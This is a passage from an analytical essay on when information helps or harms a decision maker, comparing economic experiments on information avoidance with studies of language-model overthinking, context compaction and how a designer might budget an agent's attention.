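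Stopping early can still be worthwhile to save effort. The two-step rule lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and saves 12 steps, so it is worth using if saving one step is worth more than about 0.3% of the value of a right answer.

### A stopping rule that knows the answer

To estimate how much accuracy models lose by reasoning past a right answer, Caldarella and colleagues use an oracle, a rule that stops a model at its first right answer. This rule raises Qwen3's accuracy from 55.8% to 77.9% on the science questions and from 58.3% to 91.7% on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could use it in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer, but they take the size of the gain as a sign that models fail largely because they don't stop at the right time.

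The gain is always equal to the rate of harmful overthinking, because the oracle turns every lost right answer into a success and changes nothing else. It therefore provides no separate evidence that stopping would help. It also gives the model credit for lucky guesses. Imagine an agent that knows nothing about a question with four possible answers and guesses afresh after each of five steps. Its final answer is right 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five guesses is right is

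1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76

The oracle would reach 76% accuracy, so overthinking would appear to lower the agent's accuracy by 51 points, to 25%. But no stopping rule based only on the agent's guesses could raise its accuracy above 25%.

Caldarella and colleagues respond that if the right answers were mostly lucky guesses, harmful overthinking should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest. It was less than half as common there. This is a reasonable argument that many of the lost answers were not just lucky guesses. But a model can also switch between two or three likely answers to an open question, and each switch gives the oracle another chance to stop at the right one.

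A practical stopping rule has to estimate from the reasoning whether the current answer is more likely to be right than the one the model would reach later. The oracle's gain is the most any such rule could achieve by stopping the same reasoning, just as no test can be worth more than a perfect one. The research shows that models reach right answers and then abandon them, but not how many of those answers a practical rule could save.

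### When more reasoning is worth having

The clearest sign of harm would be a model becoming less accurate, on average, when it has to reason for longer. Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked for this in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) by forcing two open models with 32 billion parameters to stop or continue at set lengths. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 contest mathematics problems. The last column deducts a penalty for reasoning, which equals half a right answer when the model uses all 16,000 tokens.

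| Tokens of reasoning | Accuracy | Accuracy minus the cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 0.34 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 0.31 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 0.29 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 0.18 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 0.05 |

At this price, the model should stop after about 4,000 tokens, even though its accuracy continues to rise until 12,000. Zhou and colleagues recommend about 6,000, which doesn't fit their own accuracy figures. A model that stops at 4,000 misses some right answers to save effort, so it is rationally ignorant of them. It should stop sooner on easy problems because it gains less from extra reasoning.

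The evidence of harm is much weaker. The drop from 55.8% to 54.9% amounts to about half a problem out of 60. The researchers' counts of changed answers also conflict with their accuracy table. They counted 61 changes from right to wrong after 8,000 tokens and only 43 from wrong to right, which on 60 problems would have lowered accuracy by 30 points, but the table shows a rise of 1.1 points. The counts therefore can't establish that longer reasoning does damage, though the accuracy figures can support a conclusion about diminishing returns.

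Stronger models also gain from reasoning, up to a point that depends on the task. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, acknowledge large gains in competition mathematics and programming. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5, on factual questions without access to a search engine. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percentage points when it went from low to medium effort. High effort more than doubled the amount of reasoning again but brought no further gain.

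None of these experiments measures how the strongest models of 2026 respond to more reasoning, so the limits found for GPT-5 and for models with 32 billion parameters may not apply to them. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether the strongest models reach a right answer and then abandon it while reasoning. Xia and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 out of their study because closed models usually encrypt their reasoning, and Caldarella and colleagues' method also needs the text of the reasoning. Anyone with access to a closed model can still compare its final accuracy at different levels of effort, which matters most for deciding how much reasoning to pay for.

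Thinking helps less with facts than with mathematics because someone who has never learned a person's birthday can't work it out by thinking longer. Zhao and colleagues show that a fixed model can't gain information about such a fact by processing what it already contains. Some reasoning may still be necessary to retrieve what the model does contain. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 percentage points on simple factual questions when its token limit rose from 256 to 1,024, because the lower limit often cut its reasoning short.

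Longer reasoning also made several models more likely to attempt questions they couldn't answer, though most had instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. When the open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned more than eight times as long, the share of simple factual questions it got wrong rose by 25 percentage points, with no steady gain in accuracy. Of the new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had previously declined. In one example, it guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and, with only its own guesses to go on, became fairly sure of the wrong date.

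Longer reasoning that produces more wrong answers does harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0. If gpt-oss-20b gets no more questions right, the extra reasoning lowers its payoff by 0.25 per question, even before counting the compute it uses. If a wrong answer loses nothing, the same change only wastes tokens. Some models gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers on the simple questions fell by 4.4 percentage points, and in 93% of the cases where it avoided a mistake, it did so by declining to answer.

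## Telling cost from harm and setting an attention budget

A voter who skips the party programmes and a language model given 30,000 tokens of filler would both do better without the extra text. But the voter would read the programmes if that took no time, whereas the filler would lower the model's accuracy even if tokens were free. The table makes the same comparison for all six cases.

| Case | Gross value | What the agent spends | Can it ignore the information? | Remedy |
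|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish voter studying the candidates | Positive but tiny | An evening | Yes | Information that is quicker to absorb |
| A decision maker with limited attention | Positive | Mental effort | Yes, if skipping takes no effort | Easier material or a higher reward |
| An AI agent searching with a broken tool | Zero | Calls, from a limited number of actions | Yes, until the actions run out | A stopping rule |
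| A player whose opponents know she is informed | Negative | Nothing | No, because they respond to what she knows | Secrecy or a binding contract |
| A cautious agent who sees the coin before betting | Negative | Nothing | It could still place the bet but won't want to | Commitment |
| A language model given irrelevant text | Negative for many models | Some computation | No, because the text changes the calculation | Removing the text, or letting a separate copy read it |

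One system can belong in several rows. Suppose an AI agent reads fifty web pages before it negotiates with another agent. Reading them costs money, the agent may reason less accurately with that much text in its context, and it may get worse offers if the other agent knows what it has read. The designer can't tell from a bad deal which of these problems occurred, so they have to change one thing at a time to find out.

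### Make the information free

The most direct test is to remove both the price of the information and the cost of processing it, then see whether the agent still does better without the information. This is fairly easy with an AI agent, because the designer can score its answers without deducting for tokens or calls and can give it extra actions to replace those it uses on the information. Doubling the action budget in the broken-tool experiment came close to this, and the small effect on accuracy suggested that the useless paragraphs did little damage.

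Paying a person for her time can offset the effort of reading, which can't be eliminated. A voter who values her evening at $10 and only wants to save effort will read the programmes for slightly more than $10. Someone who refuses $1,000 probably has another reason. Small harms are harder to detect this way. A voter who expected to lose half a cent's worth of comfort from an article would also accept slightly more than $10, so a generous payment would not reveal her reluctance.

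The test is not very informative when the gross value is zero, because an agent that neither gains nor loses from free information may accept or decline it.

### Ask what the agent would pay to avoid it

Rationally ignorant people avoid the cost of learning by not looking, so they have no reason to pay to stay ignorant. People who expect information to harm them, however, may pay to keep it from reaching them. Alain Samson, editor of the *Behavioral Economics Guide*, describes an experiment in which 7% of participants gave up $10 to avoid the result of a test for one type of herpes virus, and 12% did so for the type that causes genital herpes. The others may have wanted the result, or they may have wanted to avoid it but not enough to give up $10.

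Paying to avoid information is good evidence that the information is harmful only if the payment buys nothing except ignorance. A firm will pay for a filter that removes harmless junk mail, because someone would otherwise have to sort it. A patient who pays to skip a test may want to avoid the needle. A study of harm should therefore give the same test to people who refuse the result as to everyone else.

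The test can also miss harm that the agent doesn't foresee. An agent that expects to keep to its plan after seeing the coin won't pay to look away, although it is about to lose €0.50. A language model may likewise fail to foresee the harm from a document, so we need to run it with and without the document instead of just asking whether it would rather not see it.

### Restore the freedom to ignore

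If harm comes from the agent's inability to set information aside, giving it that ability should remove the loss. Secrecy removes the loss for Player 2 in Osborne's game, and a signed bet removes it for the cautious agent. For a language model, a separate copy can read the material and send back a short report, so the rest of the text never enters the context where the model decides. When filler text lowered Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics, moving the relevant facts to a fresh context restored most of the lost accuracy.

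The separate copy also saves the main model from processing the full text, and this saving alone could improve the net payoff. To test for harm, the designer should compare only accuracy. The copy may also miss something important, or pass on a false claim in a form that the main model is more likely to accept.

Commitment can't help people who suffer from the knowledge itself. Brown and Walasek's *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice* sorts theories of chosen ignorance into groups by what the person gains from not knowing. In the first group, people protect beliefs they find pleasant. In the second, they protect the consistency of their beliefs or their view of themselves, and in the third, they make better decisions. Savage's sick man belongs to the first group because he wants to keep hoping.

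His doctor might still help by opening the result and telling him only if his treatment should change. If no result would change the treatment, the doctor will always stay silent about it, and the man will learn nothing from the silence. This works less well if a bad result would require a new drug, because he would know what the doctor's call meant.

### Raise the stakes

Suppose an agent answers a question correctly with probability 0.70, and a right answer is worth 1. One document raises the probability to 0.74 but costs 0.06 to read. Another costs nothing to read but lowers the probability to 0.64. Reading either one leaves the agent worse off, but the two losses change differently as a right answer becomes more valuable. A third document in the table raises the probability to 0.74 but delays the answer, which reduces the agent's earnings by 8%.

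| Net value of reading | Stakes of 1 | Stakes of 1.5 | Stakes of 2 | Stakes of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.74, cost 0.06 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy 0.64, no cost | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| Accuracy 0.74, 8% lost to delay | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

When the cost is fixed, the net value at stakes k is

k × gross value − cost

Doubling the stakes makes the costly document worth reading, since it breaks even at 1.5 times the original stakes, but it also doubles the damage from the harmful one. Measuring the net value at two levels of stakes is enough to separate the gross value from the cost. If the net value rises from −0.02 to 0.02 when the stakes double, the gross value at the original stakes must be 0.04 and the cost 0.06.

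This test can mislead. The loss from the delayed document grows with the stakes, as it would if the document were harmful, but the agent would gain from reading it if it arrived at once. In *Information Acquisition with Subjective Waiting Costs*, Higashi, Hyogo and Takeoka (2018) develop a theory in which waiting reduces the whole payoff by some fraction. Their example has two equally likely states and two bets, each of which pays 100 in one state and nothing in the other. Either bet alone is worth 50, but someone who can learn about the state before choosing between them values the pair at 60. If learning reveals the state for certain, the chosen bet will pay 100, so the missing 40 could be a fee or a 40% loss from delay.

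| | Act at once | Learn for a fee of 40 | Learn and lose 40% to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Payoffs ten times as large | 500 | 960 | 600 |
| 100 added to every payoff | 150 | 160 | 120 |

Multiplying the payoffs makes learning for a fee much more attractive, but if learning causes a delay instead, the gain stays at 20%. Adding 100 to every payoff doesn't change the gain from learning for a fee, but it makes learning with a delay a mistake, because the agent also has to wait for the extra 100. For the same reason, Higashi and colleagues predict that an investor will stop studying a project sooner if it looks more profitable on average.

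This suggests repairing the stakes test by giving the agent a flat bonus of 1 when it answers, whether it is right or wrong. The harmful document still causes a loss of 0.06, but the loss from the delayed one grows from 0.02 to 0.10. Delivering the delayed document instantly would also distinguish cost from harm.

The test can also go wrong if people read more carefully when more is at stake, because it then no longer compares the same information. Detecting small effects also takes a lot of data. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.74 from 0.70 with reasonable confidence takes about 1,000 separate questions per condition, although fewer may be enough if the agent answers the same questions in both conditions.

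### Free information that people leave unread

Samson reports that Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein use the term "active information avoidance" only when people know the information is available and access is free. This excludes Downs's voter, who would have to give up an evening, and Friedman's voter, who doesn't know the facts exist. But a free leaflet still takes ten minutes to read, so someone who meets the definition may only be saving effort.

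*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) reports experiments that help separate these motives. They start from a game in which a participant chooses between option A, which pays her 60 cents, and option B, which pays her 50. One option also gives another person 50 cents and the other gives that person 10, but she doesn't know which is which. She can find out with a click before choosing. In six studies, between 62% and 73% of participants chose without looking.

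A natural explanation is that they wanted the extra 10 cents without having to feel selfish, in which case the information harmed them. To check, Exley and Kessler changed who received the money. In one version, both amounts went to other people, so nobody needed to avoid the information to protect a selfish choice. In another, the participant kept both amounts.

| Version of the game, May 2021 | Share who chose without looking |
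|---|---|
| One amount for the participant, one for someone else | 65% |
| Both amounts for other people | 56% |
| Both amounts for the participant | 55% |
| As in the first row, but she must first say whether she wants to look | 21% |

Concern about seeming selfish therefore accounts for about 9 of the 65 percentage points, or 14% of the avoidance. Across the six studies, the share ranged from 14% to 34%. Avoidance fell by another 7 to 12 points when Exley and Kessler changed the payoffs to remove two other motives, the wish to avoid choosing between two people's interests and the wish to avoid disappointing news.

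The version in which the participant keeps everything is the most puzzling. Without looking, her best choice is A, which pays an average of 90 cents. If she looks, she can get $1.00 in one state and $1.10 in the other, so the click is worth an average of 15 cents. If clicking takes ten seconds, that is $54 an hour, yet more than half of the participants did not click. Probably few of them had compared the benefit with the effort.

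In a study from the same month with payoffs ten times as high, 73% of participants in the ordinary game still chose without looking. If they had mainly been saving effort, the higher payoffs should have lowered that share. Asking participants first whether they wanted to look cut avoidance by two-thirds. Exley and Kessler suggest that the ordinary game lets people act out of laziness, inattention or confusion. Part of the drop may come from random clicking, since someone who clicks at random will look half the time with two buttons and a third of the time with three.

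Many of these people seem to have overlooked the question, rather than being rationally ignorant or afraid of what they would learn, and a prompt was enough to make them look. Most took part online for small sums, so the proportions may be very different for a medical test.

### Is every harm a hidden cost?

Some people would reject the distinction these tests rely on. Wheeler describes and disputes the view that every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves a hidden cost of learning, which the agent can weigh against the benefit in the usual way once someone identifies it. A related view is that if there is no hidden cost, the agent must be irrational.

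Player 2 in Osborne's game gets the information for free and makes no mistake, but still loses 1.7. This loss differs from a fee, even if one calls it the cost of being known to be informed. A cheaper source of information wouldn't reduce it, multiplying everyone's payoffs by ten would raise it to 17, and a contract can remove it.

For people who decide alone, Wheeler relies on the coin example. The agent sees the coin for free and is certain that it will keep its preferences, update in the standard way for a set of probabilities, and follow its worst-case rule. Nothing here counts as a cost, so the defender has to say that the rule is irrational. This reply has some force, because the agent ends up with a worse plan under every probability it considers possible. But the argument is circular if the only evidence of irrationality is that the agent turns down free information.

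Calling an imperfect agent irrational doesn't determine what she should do, either. Neth's Ann is right to allow for mistakes she might make, and it doesn't help her to hear that a perfect reasoner would look.

De Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017) study how to use people's preferences between sets of options to identify information costs that are difficult to measure directly. As Dean explains, one condition is that people with such costs never object to an extra option, since they don't have to use it. The theory of delay by Higashi and colleagues has the same condition.

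The cautious agent violates it. If the agent can't avoid seeing the coin, it would pay up to €0.50 to have the sure loss removed from its options, because removing that option would force it to place the bet. A fee or a delay can't explain why someone would pay to lose an option.

Even when information has a real cost, subtracting that cost from the payoff may not be valid. *Costly information acquisition* (Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck, 2020) analyses choices in which simple subtraction doesn't work, including cases with an unknown delay. Hyogo and Takeoka point out that such a cost depends on the benefits of the information. In the example with two bets, the delay takes 40 from the original payoffs and 400 from payoffs ten times as large. The delay is still a cost, since instant delivery would remove the loss, but no single number describes it at all stakes. The test of making information free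 therefore works in more cases than the formula of gross value minus cost.

Savage doubted that his own theory could account for the cost of thinking. In a 1967 draft, which Wheeler quotes, he imagined a person who must bet on a distant digit of π. Suppose a right answer pays $10. A guess is worth $1 on average, and calculating the digit adds $9, so she shouldn't calculate it if the computer time costs $20. But under the theory, she must believe everything that follows logically from what she knows, so she should already be certain of the digit, and calculating it would have no value. Savage suspected that trying to include such costs in the theory would lead to a paradox, but he had no proof.

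This is a serious problem for treating all exceptions as costs and leaving the rest to Bayesian methods. Those methods can compare a cost with a benefit once both are known, but it may be impossible to find the benefit of a thought without having it. The hidden-cost view still holds in a narrower form. When a person with exact probabilities and reliable reasoning decides alone and turns down information, it is sensible to look first for effort, delay or some way the information changes the outcome.

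### Letting a model decide what to summarise

AI agents face a budgeting problem whenever their context fills up. Usually the harness decides when to replace older text with a summary. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, NVIDIA, November 2026) compares this with letting the model choose when to summarise and which parts.

Their harness started compaction at 80% of the context limit and kept the initial instructions and the ten most recent events, such as tool calls and their results, word for word. When the model controlled compaction, it could see how full its context was and was instructed to consider compaction only from 85%. The researchers set limits between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens. One test had 90 questions about US government finances that required searching a large collection of documents, and the other had 22 machine-learning competitions.

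At a limit of 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained mainly in accuracy, answering 56% of the finance questions correctly when it managed its own context, compared with 21% when the harness managed it. Kimi K3's accuracy rose only from 41% to 43%, but it processed 36 million tokens instead of 62 million.

The other models benefited less. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by a smaller amount, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than with the harness except at large limits. Opus used compaction on only 4% of tasks. At a limit of 64,000 tokens, it usually answered when warned about space instead of making room to continue. On the machine-learning competitions, which need far less context, the choice of method mattered little except at the tightest limits.

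The models could also summarise too soon when they had plenty of room left. After Devoto and colleagues removed the instruction to wait until the context was 85% full, Kimi K3 typically started at 29% of a 128,000-token limit, leaving about 91,000 tokens unused. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 40% of a 256,000-token limit. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, both models scored about 8 percentage points lower without the instruction than when the harness controlled the timing. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus showed no comparable loss.

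Early compaction removes text while there is still room for it. Saving tokens could justify the loss only if the tokens saved on each question were worth more than 0.08 of a right answer. Kimi K3's training penalised overly long attempts, and Devoto and colleagues suggest that this may have taught it to save space even when it has room. The loss also suggests that much of the older text was useful to these two models. In the long web searches, however, removing old results helped, so a designer can't assume either that old text is harmful or that it is harmless.

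With 90 questions, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 7 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The 35-point gain for GPT-6.1 Sol is far too large to be chance, but a loss of 8 points could be. The loss is more believable because it appeared in two models, and repeated runs on the same questions should reduce the error, but it needs confirmation. The small limits also only imitate longer tasks. Part of the harness's poor result at 32,000 tokens may come from its rule of keeping the last ten events, however long they are.

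The NVIDIA system archives the original text when it compacts it into a summary, and the model can retrieve any part of it later. GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved archived text after at least 19% of its compactions, Kimi K3 after at least 7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro after at least 3%. The researchers didn't compare archiving with deletion, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Still, storage takes few resources, and a model can't predict which details it will need. An archive gives the model nearly the freedom to ignore, because the text stays available without affecting every later calculation.

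A shorter context doesn't always take less computation. Systems that run language models normally reuse earlier calculations as long as the start of the text stays the same, so an edit in the middle makes them reprocess everything after it. Devoto and colleagues reused the calculations for the unchanged text after an edit, and reduced the computation needed to read each request by 4% to 15% without a measurable loss of accuracy. They tested this on only one model, Qwen3.6-27B.

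### A budget for an artificial agent

The following procedure is an inference from the six cases. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Measure the gross value first. Run the agent on the same tasks with and without a type of material, and compare the results before deducting anything for tokens, calls or time. If another party can find out what the agent has read, include that party's response.
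2. If the gross value is negative, don't try to fix it with a lower price. Keep the material out of the context, let a separate copy read it and report, bind the agent to its plan, or keep its knowledge private. Then measure again.
3. If the gross value is positive, express the costs in the same unit as the payoff. Count an action as expensive if the agent may run out of actions, and treat delay as a percentage of everything the agent stands to earn.
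4. Continue while the expected improvement from reading, including what the agent could do next, is greater than the cost. Two searches may be worth making together even if one alone is not.
5. Turn this into a simple rule before the agent starts work, and let the harness enforce it. Working out the value of every search can use more resources than it saves. Try the rule on sources that recover late as well as on sources that never do.
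6. Summarise when space is actually short, and archive the originals. Repeat the measurements when the model, the stakes or the type of task changes.

The same procedure applies to reasoning. A designer can compare a model's accuracy at different reasoning lengths to see whether extra steps only waste tokens or harm more answers than they improve.

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time without help, and the designer has measured the following effects, each on its own.

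| Material | Accuracy | Cost | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product manual | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Read it |
| Old logs in the agent's context | 0.64 | 0.01 | −0.07 | Keep them out |
| Old logs read by a separate copy | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Use the copy |
| A database search | 0.74 | 0.06 | −0.02 | Skip it at these stakes |

A designer who looks only at net values might decide that the logs and the database are both bad for the agent, and remove them. With the database, the designer would be mistaking a cost for harm, and the agent could not search it when a question is worth twice as much and the search would gain 0.02. Deleting the logs would give up the 0.01 that a separate copy could have gained from them. Agents that had to work from shortened records of their own account balances made more mistakes for a similar reason, because the designer had removed text they needed.

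The opposite error is to treat harmful logs as merely expensive. A designer who does this may look for cheaper tokens or a larger context window. Halving the cost of the logs improves their net value only from −0.07 to −0.065, and the agent may then read more of them because each seems like a better bargain. If the questions become twice as valuable, the designer may think the logs are now worth reading, but at the original price their net value falls to −0.13.

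Falling prices make both errors worse. If the price of the database search drops from 0.06 to 0.01, an agent that can't use it gives up 0.03 on every question, while an agent that budgets only by price will fill its context with logs.
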